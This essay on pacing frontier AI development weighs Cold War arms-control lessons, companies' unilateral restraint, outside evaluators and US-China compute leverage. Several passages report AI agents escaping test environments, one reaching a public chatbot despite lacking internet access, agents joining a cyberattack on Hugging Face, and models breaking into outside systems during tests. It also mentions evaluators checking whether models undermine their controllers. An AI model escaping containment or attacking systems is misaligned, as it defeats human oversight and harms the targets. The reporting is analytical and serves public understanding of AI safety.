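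### How much the buildups explain

Woolf objects that supporters of leverage often start with a successful treaty, look back for earlier military spending, and conclude that the spending caused the treaty. American defence spending rose by 34% between 1981 and 1986, but START made no progress while it was rising. The treaty took nine years, partly because the two sides had to agree on how to count new American weapons. Woolf accepts that the buildup may have contributed to the treaty, and that nobody can rerun the ABM talks without Safeguard.

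The delay is weaker evidence than Woolf suggests, because a rival may wait to see whether the weapons will appear, as Moscow seems to have done in Europe. Cooper agrees that leaders, budgets and domestic politics matter, and he calls his own evidence circumstantial. But he thinks agreements have followed American buildups too often to be a coincidence. His main examples are all negotiations that produced treaties, however, and buildups would look less successful if he also counted MIRVs.

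| Weapon | Built to trade? | Traded? | What it may have bought | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Largely | Mostly | Limits on missile defences and a freeze on launchers | Soviet scientists doubted that national defences could work |
| MIRVs | No | No | A temporary lead in warheads, then equal ceilings | The Soviet Union caught up |
| Air- and sea-launched cruise missiles | Partly | No | Very little | Limits were hard to verify |
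| NATO's missiles in Europe | Partly | Yes, after deployment | The destruction of about 1,750 Soviet missiles | Gorbachev wanted to cut military costs |
| MX | Partly | Only in START II, which never took effect | Possibly some pressure for cuts in heavy missiles | Soviet and Russian economic weakness |
| SDI | No | No | Possibly the Soviet return to talks in 1985 | Pressure from NATO's missiles |

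When New START expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia became legally free to deploy more long-range warheads. The treaty's limits were already unverified because Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. Cooper wanted the United States to begin its buildup when the treaty expired, but he expected results to take years, so the ten months since then are too short to test his plan.

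## First steps by AI companies and how others responded

Cooper expected his buildup to take years to produce results. AI companies have already begun to test the opposite approach, unilateral restraint. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic restrained itself in several ways without waiting for an agreement, and asked competitors and governments to follow. Earlier that year, it had withdrawn a much stronger promise to stop alone if necessary.

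### Promises to pause alone

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, it would pause training until the measures caught up, whether or not its competitors paused too.

In February 2026, the company made the promise conditional. Under the third version of the policy, when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a lead. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. OpenAI had given itself similar flexibility in April 2025, when it wrote in its revised Preparedness Framework that it might adjust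 its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

This is the fear of exploitation that Jervis thought drives the security dilemma. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated it with rough numbers. In the example, Anthropic thinks advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly but only 60% if a competitor does, so stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

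Stopping could still be worthwhile if it persuaded the others to stop. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would rise to 95% if everyone slowed down, and let *q* be the probability that competitors follow Anthropic's example. Stopping then gives a 95*q* + 60(1 − *q*) percent chance of a good outcome, which is more than 80% only if *q* is above 57%. Few people in the industry would have put *q* that high in February.

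The change in policy also gave outsiders a reason to discount the company's next promise. Reagan's officials had similarly discounted Gorbachev's moratorium because they remembered how the previous one had ended.

Anthropic now also publishes safety goals with target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around the filters that stop people from using its models to make biological weapons, ahead of a January 2027 target. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and meeting a research goal early is much easier for a company than halting its main business.

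After February, Anthropic began calling for a slowdown that others would share. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that the company wanted it to be possible to slow or temporarily pause AI development. OpenAI said that same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could, in theory, stop itself.

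### Amodei's plan and the race to the top

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that recursive self-improvement could soon outpace people's ability to understand and control AI models. The other was an incident that July, when thousands of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a closed test environment and hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

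He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He believed that even an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

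1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Besides checking its practices, they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

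Amodei thought the first step was essential for verifying any later promise about pace, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Bush and Gorbachev had no equivalent in 1991, so nobody could check all of their pledges.

Competition law is an obstacle to the second step because it can prevent rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004. Until the law is clearer, one of the safer ways for companies to coordinate is to take public steps that others are free to copy.

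Amodei expects other companies to copy good practices through what he calls a "race to the top". In his November essay, he wrote that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

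Osgood wanted a rival to reciprocate because it had become less afraid. In Amodei's race to the top, a company copies a practice to avoid losing staff and customers, so it does not have to trust Anthropic. Suppose using outside evaluators does a company 3 points of harm in time and lost secrecy, but brings 4 points of benefit in recruits and reputation. The company will use them whatever it thinks of its competitors. If a long delay in training does 8 points of harm and brings the same 4 points of benefit, the company will not delay. The race to the top should therefore spread visible practices with small drawbacks much more easily than it spreads a slowdown.

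Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, but that a safety-minded company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its competitors into both. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff if even the best current safety practice is far from good enough. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

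### How competitors answered the first step

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on 12 September, about a day after Amodei's announcement. He agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced, called giving outside evaluators employee-like access a great idea, and said OpenAI would do the same. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that he accepted the shift would have a downside. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted only "Dario is right."

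Anthropic carried out its promise first. According to its October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, six staff of the nonprofit METR received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports themselves. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with a weaker version. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the people and systems controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded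 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

Many safety researchers told NPR that this fell far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the programme as a voluntary arrangement with credible partners. Osgood would probably have counted it as reciprocation, since he expected a rival's response to differ from the original step. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders can tell how much its findings cover.

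Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI credited the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies made with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the Accord called for steps similar to Anthropic's across the industry.

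Google and Meta have taken part through the same process. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that they had agreed, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. No Chinese developer was among the six.

### Matching and other causes

Anthropic's example was only one of several pressures on these companies in the autumn of 2026.

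| Date | Response | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Altman promises to match Anthropic's evaluators | OpenAI had already been discussing pacing for weeks |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a halt to training its most advanced models | One of its agents had escaped from a test environment five days earlier |
| 29 September | Companies and the White House agree on the Accord | The summer's incidents and government pressure |
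| 16 November | OpenAI names its outside assessors | The Accord |
| 30 November | OpenAI calls for limits on superintelligence | Public alarm and the prospect of new laws |

OpenAI's September halt was a reaction to a security failure, as Kahn (2026) shows in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, though it looks like the most impressive response because the company actually stopped training. An agent that was supposed to have no internet access had found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had also stopped training for two weeks in late July, after the attack on Hugging Face and well before Amodei's essay. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services continued as usual during the second halt, and that OpenAI said it might have to pause again as its models became more capable.

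Altman's promise of 12 September is a better example of matching because it came quickly, covered the same measure and explicitly referred to Anthropic. But OpenAI might have invited evaluators in without Amodei's example, since it had just suffered the industry's worst known incident and needed to restore confidence.

The case that Anthropic influenced the Accord is weaker. Amodei published his plan less than three weeks before the Accord, so he may have affected what it contained. But the administration also had the July letter and a summer of hacking by AI agents to respond to.

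New laws became more likely after the Democrats won control of Congress in November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) notes that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' House leader, had promised in September to make AI regulation a top priority. A company gives up little by inviting outside evaluators early if it expects the law to require them soon.

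Anthropic was under pressure too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, some because they thought it had pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Its models had also broken into outside systems during tests that summer. Qianlong says Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

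### The steps of November

Amodei announced further measures on 30 November:

- **Training.** Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values, and to make its weights harder to steal. The weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.
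- **Release.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Some news reports treated this as part of the six-week delay, but it depends on the filters and has no fixed length. The company had also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its controls.
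- **Staff.** Dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were moving from the teams that build the models.
- **Research.** As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

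Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay. He also presented these measures as first steps towards laws that would bind every company. He wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and thinks the government should be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

### What the delay costs and what it achieves

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest competitor, six weeks would be almost half of it. METR also estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, six weeks now brings about as much progress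 as twelve weeks used to.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reached a very different figure by asking how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining one model six weeks later | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait, kept up as AI development accelerates | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
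| A 60–90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |

On these figures, only about 5–7% of the six-week delay turns into a delay in dangerous capabilities, mainly because research continues during the delay and Anthropic can start the later run with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and all the estimates are highly uncertain. But even if the effect were several times the estimated 2–3 days, it would be short compared with the year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

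The 14-day wait is less dramatic than the training delay but probably matters more. It slows the process by which each model helps build the next, and Anthropic would repeat it with every important model. It also lets the company practise a method that governments might later require for longer periods.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei was measuring Anthropic's position relative to its competitors and Lifland was measuring the progress of AI. A company can lose sales and prestige through a delay that hardly changes when anyone builds a dangerous model.

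It is unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although investors may have been reacting to rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. But if delaying a training run raised its share price, even a company that cared only about appearances would do it, so the delay is weak evidence of sincerity under the costly-signal test. The release pause and the staff transfers are better evidence, because they take revenue and skilled people away from the main business.

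The more a safety practice helps a company recruit and sell, the faster competitors will copy it, but the less it proves about anyone's intentions. This is a general weakness of the race to the top as a way of building trust.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend the next few weeks and its computing power on later stages of training. Reagan had made the same complaint about Gorbachev, that the Soviets had finished their tests before they stopped. The United States had no way to check this from inside the Soviet programme in 1985, but METR's staff might be able to check it at Anthropic, if their access extends to the training schedule and they publish what they find.

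OpenAI's troubles may also have made the delay safer for Anthropic. RogerDearnaley said that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic was giving up an advantage it had recently gained, and was less likely to fall behind.

A short delay like this is much easier to justify than a full stop. In the earlier example, suppose a six-week delay lowers the chance of a good outcome only from 80% to 79% if nobody follows. Anthropic would then need a 6% chance of persuading the others to slow down to justify the delay, compared with 57% for a full stop. But a six-week delay is also much less likely to persuade them.

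OpenAI responded within hours with a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman also pointed to OpenAI's September halt. Altman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same. Amodei had written that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Both men left their own companies to decide whether these conditions had been met.

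Five days later, it was too early to tell whether any competitor would respond by delaying its own training. The companies had also not agreed on what kind of restraint to match. Amodei prefers to hold back models until safety measures catch up, while Altman wants to limit how far models surpass people. Altman has described to his employees three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover, if it had not already, how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

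## Whether slowing down would cost the United States leverage over China

Altman and Amodei both want frontier AI to advance more slowly, but they cannot slow down their Chinese competitors. If Chinese companies took the lead, Beijing would have less reason to accept limits on AI. How much a slowdown would weaken the American position depends on where American leverage comes from. Some people think it comes from having the best models, and others from having the most compute. American officials have also used AI chip sales in bargaining.

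### Three positions on slowing down

President Trump wants to race, and told reporters in Ireland in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Later that month he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using.

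Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes a fuller case for racing. A country can win by reaching superintelligence first, or by producing the open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would hurt the United States in both contests. Amodei wants tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw a model that millions of people have downloaded. China already leads in open-weight models. Users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese family of models, three billion times in six months, and Leavy expects its popularity in developing countries to give Beijing great influence.

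This resembles Cooper's argument that a rival that is ahead has little reason to sign an agreement. But Trump and Leavy treat the lead as something to keep rather than trade. If Beijing expects the United States to race no matter what China offers, it has no reason to offer anything. Reagan's supporters created the same problem when they refused to trade the Strategic Defense Initiative.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would do almost the opposite. They want a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to get an international slowdown. If they failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing. The United States would also try to slow China down.

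Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risks very small. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks Chinese cooperation is probably essential.

A pause would be a fairly strong signal under Kydd's theory, because a government that only wanted to win would be reluctant to give up months of its lead. But it would be a much larger first step than Osgood recommended, and could look like the loss of nerve he warned about. OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 after its agents escaped, so Beijing might also conclude that the Americans had paused because they had lost control of their models, not because they wanted a deal.

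Amodei wants to slow down at home and keep the controls on exports of AI chips to China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses a passage in which he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He feared that those projects would ignore the dangers that American companies were trying to avoid. He also thought that China could use its AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones, even if nothing went wrong.

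Amodei had described a similar plan to ChinaTalk in early 2025. He said that export controls might give the United States a lead over China, and that if the lead were two years, the country could perhaps spend six months of it on safety. The same share of the 6-to-12-month lead he described in November 2026 would be six weeks to three months. Even the whole lead would not cover the extra year or two he hopes to gain, so his plan needs either a larger lead or Chinese cooperation.

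Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation, also wants to slow down at home, but thinks the United States has enough of a lead in compute to do so. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the country's real advantage is this multiyear lead, not its lead of a few months in research.

| Position | Main source of leverage | What China would gain by cooperating |
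|---|---|---|
| Race (Trump, Leavy) | The best models and the most widely used ones | No specific offer |
| Pause first (Lifland) | The threat to resume work and slow China down | A shared slowdown |
| Slow at home and keep the chip controls (Amodei, Parrack) | Compute | Safety cooperation, but no more chips |

### How far ahead the United States is

The United States has a much larger lead in compute than in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of total compute at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. Parrack's figure for October 2026 is 9 to 1, though the two estimates may measure different things.

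China also makes far fewer advanced chips. An analysis cited in an Anthropic policy paper projected that the chips made by China's Huawei would have 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, The Decoder reports. China's overall share of computing power is higher partly because its companies also use American chips, some of them smuggled.

Chip sales are the least developed source of leverage. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

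| Possible leverage | American position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead (Amodei) | November 2026 |
| Models | A few months ahead (Parrack) | October 2026 |
| National compute | About 9 to 1 (Parrack) | October 2026 |
| Compute of leading labs | About 3.5 to 1 (Parrack) | October 2026 |
| Chip sales | H200 available under licence, with few Chinese orders (Bessent) | November 2026 |

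Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that people rarely explain what a lead in AI would allow a country to do. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has better robots or uses AI in more factories. A higher score on a general test matters much less than, for example, a cyberweapon that the other side cannot detect. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained crews, which a model alone cannot supply.

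A very large lead could be dangerous too. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Chinese leaders would want to act before the American advantage became permanent. This is the security dilemma again, because a lead that Americans regard as protection could look like a threat to Beijing.

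### Forethought's argument, step by step

Parrack assumes that pacing is a good idea for safety and asks only whether the United States can afford it. In his version, companies might cap the compute they use for AI research, while people went on using AI as before. His argument has five main steps:

1. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.
2. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one. The ratio is presumably smaller because American compute is spread over more companies.
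3. More compute lets a lab run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. But some work has to wait for earlier results, so 3.5 times the compute might make research only about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally capable.
4. The American lab can therefore use part of its compute to keep up and spend the rest on safety and security.
5. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of them in its economy and armed forces.

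The figures in the third step fit a rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. Under that rule, an American lab could match a Chinese lab's speed using 29% of its compute. If it used 57%, twice the Chinese lab's total, it would still work about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would grow. It could use the other 43% to make its models safer and harder to steal.

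For the fifth step, suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China spends half a unit on research and one American lab matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for other uses against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much, which is the figure Parrack uses. If four American companies each spent half a unit, the ratio would still be 14 to 1. He thinks this advantage would let the United States put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. Even so, an attacker may need to find only one weakness that all the defenders have missed.

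Parrack also thinks a slower pace might not delay American companies much. Forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and it had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Companies that took more care might avoid some of those delays.

The estimate of 1.9 is the weakest part of the argument. If American labs had been working that much faster for long, they would have gained almost a year on China every year, yet Amodei puts the gap at no more than about a year. Chinese labs may be keeping up by copying American work. Compute may also have mattered less when people did most of the research. Parrack expects it to matter more as AI models take over that work, so 1.9 is better treated as a forecast than a description of the last few years.

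### Pooled compute, leaking controls and stolen models

Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute while the United States cannot. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats this as a real danger, arguing that each country's total compute matters less than whether China can gather enough for one lab to match the Americans. When a leading American cluster had about 100,000 AI chips, the paper judged that China had access to enough chips to match it and might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But it expected that by 2030 a single frontier model could require millions of chips, which would be much harder for China to assemble.

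An invented example shows how much difference pooling could make. Suppose China has 100 units of compute and the United States has 900, of which the leading American lab has 90. At Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1, the leading Chinese lab has about 26. The last column uses the square-root rule.

| Situation | American lab | Chinese lab | American research speed relative to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack's ratio | 90 | 26 | 1.9 |
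| China puts half its compute into one project | 90 | 50 | 1.3 |
| Export controls leak and Chinese compute doubles | 90 | 52 | 1.3 |
| Both | 90 | 100 | 0.95 |

If both things happened, the American lab would be slightly slower than the Chinese one even at full speed, and any slowdown would put it further behind. The United States could respond by pooling half of its compute in one project. That would give it 450 units against China's 100 and make its research about 2.1 times as fast as China's. But the American companies are fierce rivals, and competition law already makes it hard for them to agree even on safety measures.

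The figures also show why Parrack's case depends on export controls, which Chinese labs can partly evade. The Decoder reports that they do so by smuggling chips and by using American chips in foreign data centres. The labs also train models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an earlier analysis, called American enforcement mediocre and predicted that China would still rely partly on smuggled chips in 2027 and 2028. It also predicted that Chinese manufacturers would need many years to catch up, because only one company, in the Netherlands, has ever made the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

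On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the controls, including on foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. If the new rules work, they will close one of these gaps but do nothing about distillation.

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by stealing models or research secrets. Citing a 2024 RAND study, he says that the labs are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign government. Theft threatens the lead in models more than the lead in compute, because China would get the model but not the data centres, and could still run far fewer copies than the United States. The risk of theft is also a reason for pacing, provided that the labs use the time to improve their security, as Anthropic said it would during its six-week delay.

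The United States might also slow down too much by mistake and fall behind. If it fell three months behind but its labs could then work 1.9 times as fast as China's, they would gain 0.9 months every month and catch up in a little over three months. At only 1.3 times China's speed, they would need ten months. In practice they might need longer, because China would have the better AI researchers during that time.

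A moderate slowdown would probably reduce the American lead in models but do little damage to the lead in compute. Since compute is harder to copy or steal than models are, the United States would keep most of its leverage, as long as the controls hold and its labs can speed up again when necessary. A long pause by the United States alone is much riskier. If the country were six months ahead and China continued at full speed, a six-month pause would use up the entire lead.

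### AI chips as a bargaining chip

The United States has already traded access to AI chips. In April 2025 it stopped exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it agreed to let sales resume. Bessent described the restriction as a negotiating chip in trade talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its removal to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. That autumn, the United States suspended a rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

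The United States therefore received minerals and money for its concessions, not Chinese restraint in AI. This shows that Beijing will bargain when chips are involved, but not that it would limit its own models to get them.

The small number of orders for the H200 raises doubts about how much Beijing values it. Bessent attributed the low demand to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. If so, an offer of more H200s would probably win few concessions. China might concede more for Nvidia's best chips, but those would also do the most to help it catch up.

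Anthropic's executives think the United States should not sell China any powerful AI chips. In testimony to the Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could help China catch up. Amodei has argued that the real danger to the American lead is filling Chinese data centres with American chips that China cannot make itself, rather than state regulation of AI.

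A good reason to treat AI chips differently from Cold War weapons is that trading away chip controls would send China chips that add to its compute, whereas the United States destroyed the missiles NATO traded away in 1987. Each sale would also shrink the advantage that was supposed to make Beijing negotiate, and the United States could not take the chips back if China broke the agreement.

But if Beijing is certain that the controls will never be relaxed, it has no reason to make concessions to have them lifted. Anthropic answers this in a paper on AI in 2028 with two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its controls and keeps its advantage in compute. In the other, it fails to act and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic thinks China is more likely to engage on safety in the first, which fits Cooper's view of why rivals negotiate. But the paper gives no example of China responding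 this way.

Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it also has a commercial interest in holding them back. But it has given up some business for its position by refusing since September 2025 to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese entities. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* takes the opposite view of the controls, arguing that the aggressive American approach risks conflict and undermines progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

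Amodei's plan combines pressure with an offer of talks, as NATO's dual-track strategy did in 1979. But he wants cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls", so his plan, unlike NATO's, would keep China under the same restrictions even if it cooperated.

### What the two governments have agreed

In mid-September 2026, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and the two governments agreed there on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement. The dialogue would cover risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence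 Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text called it the "AI Dialogue".

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued its working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

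In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before releasing them. This could make later agreements easier to verify, because inspectors from both countries would need tests that both trusted. But the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

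Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but gave no details of what they would require. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue to compare testing methods, as Bessent had hoped.

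The military agreement deals with a real danger, but neither country gives up much by making it, because neither needs to let AI start a major operation on its own to compete. The agreement would also be very difficult to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or simply approved an AI model's recommendation. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

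*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant who thought both governments might start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. The idea resembles Osgood's proposal. But the United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the summit, and the trade truce lasted only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

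### What Chinese officials say about risk and American restraint

Chinese leaders openly acknowledge that AI is dangerous. According to the official account of the Washington talks in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep the technology under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he repeated the point about human control and called for more coordination on AI's security risks. Between the two summits, China's government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

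In Washington, Xi also said that the two countries should each use their strengths rather than guard against each other. The export controls are an obvious example of such guarding. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said in October it firmly opposed the American sanctions. Beijing therefore presents safety as a reason for the United States to relax restrictions that Amodei defends on safety grounds.

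Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay showed how hard it is to combine restraint with pressure. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The foreign ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, gathered three Chinese researchers to criticise him. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China but wanted to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

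Osgood predicted this kind of response in his fifth rule, which is against mixing threats with conciliation. Amodei offered to slow his own company and asked Washington to restrict China in the same essay, and Chinese officials responded to the restrictions. They might have been just as critical without the offer, since China wants the chips either way, but the offer did not make the restrictions more acceptable.

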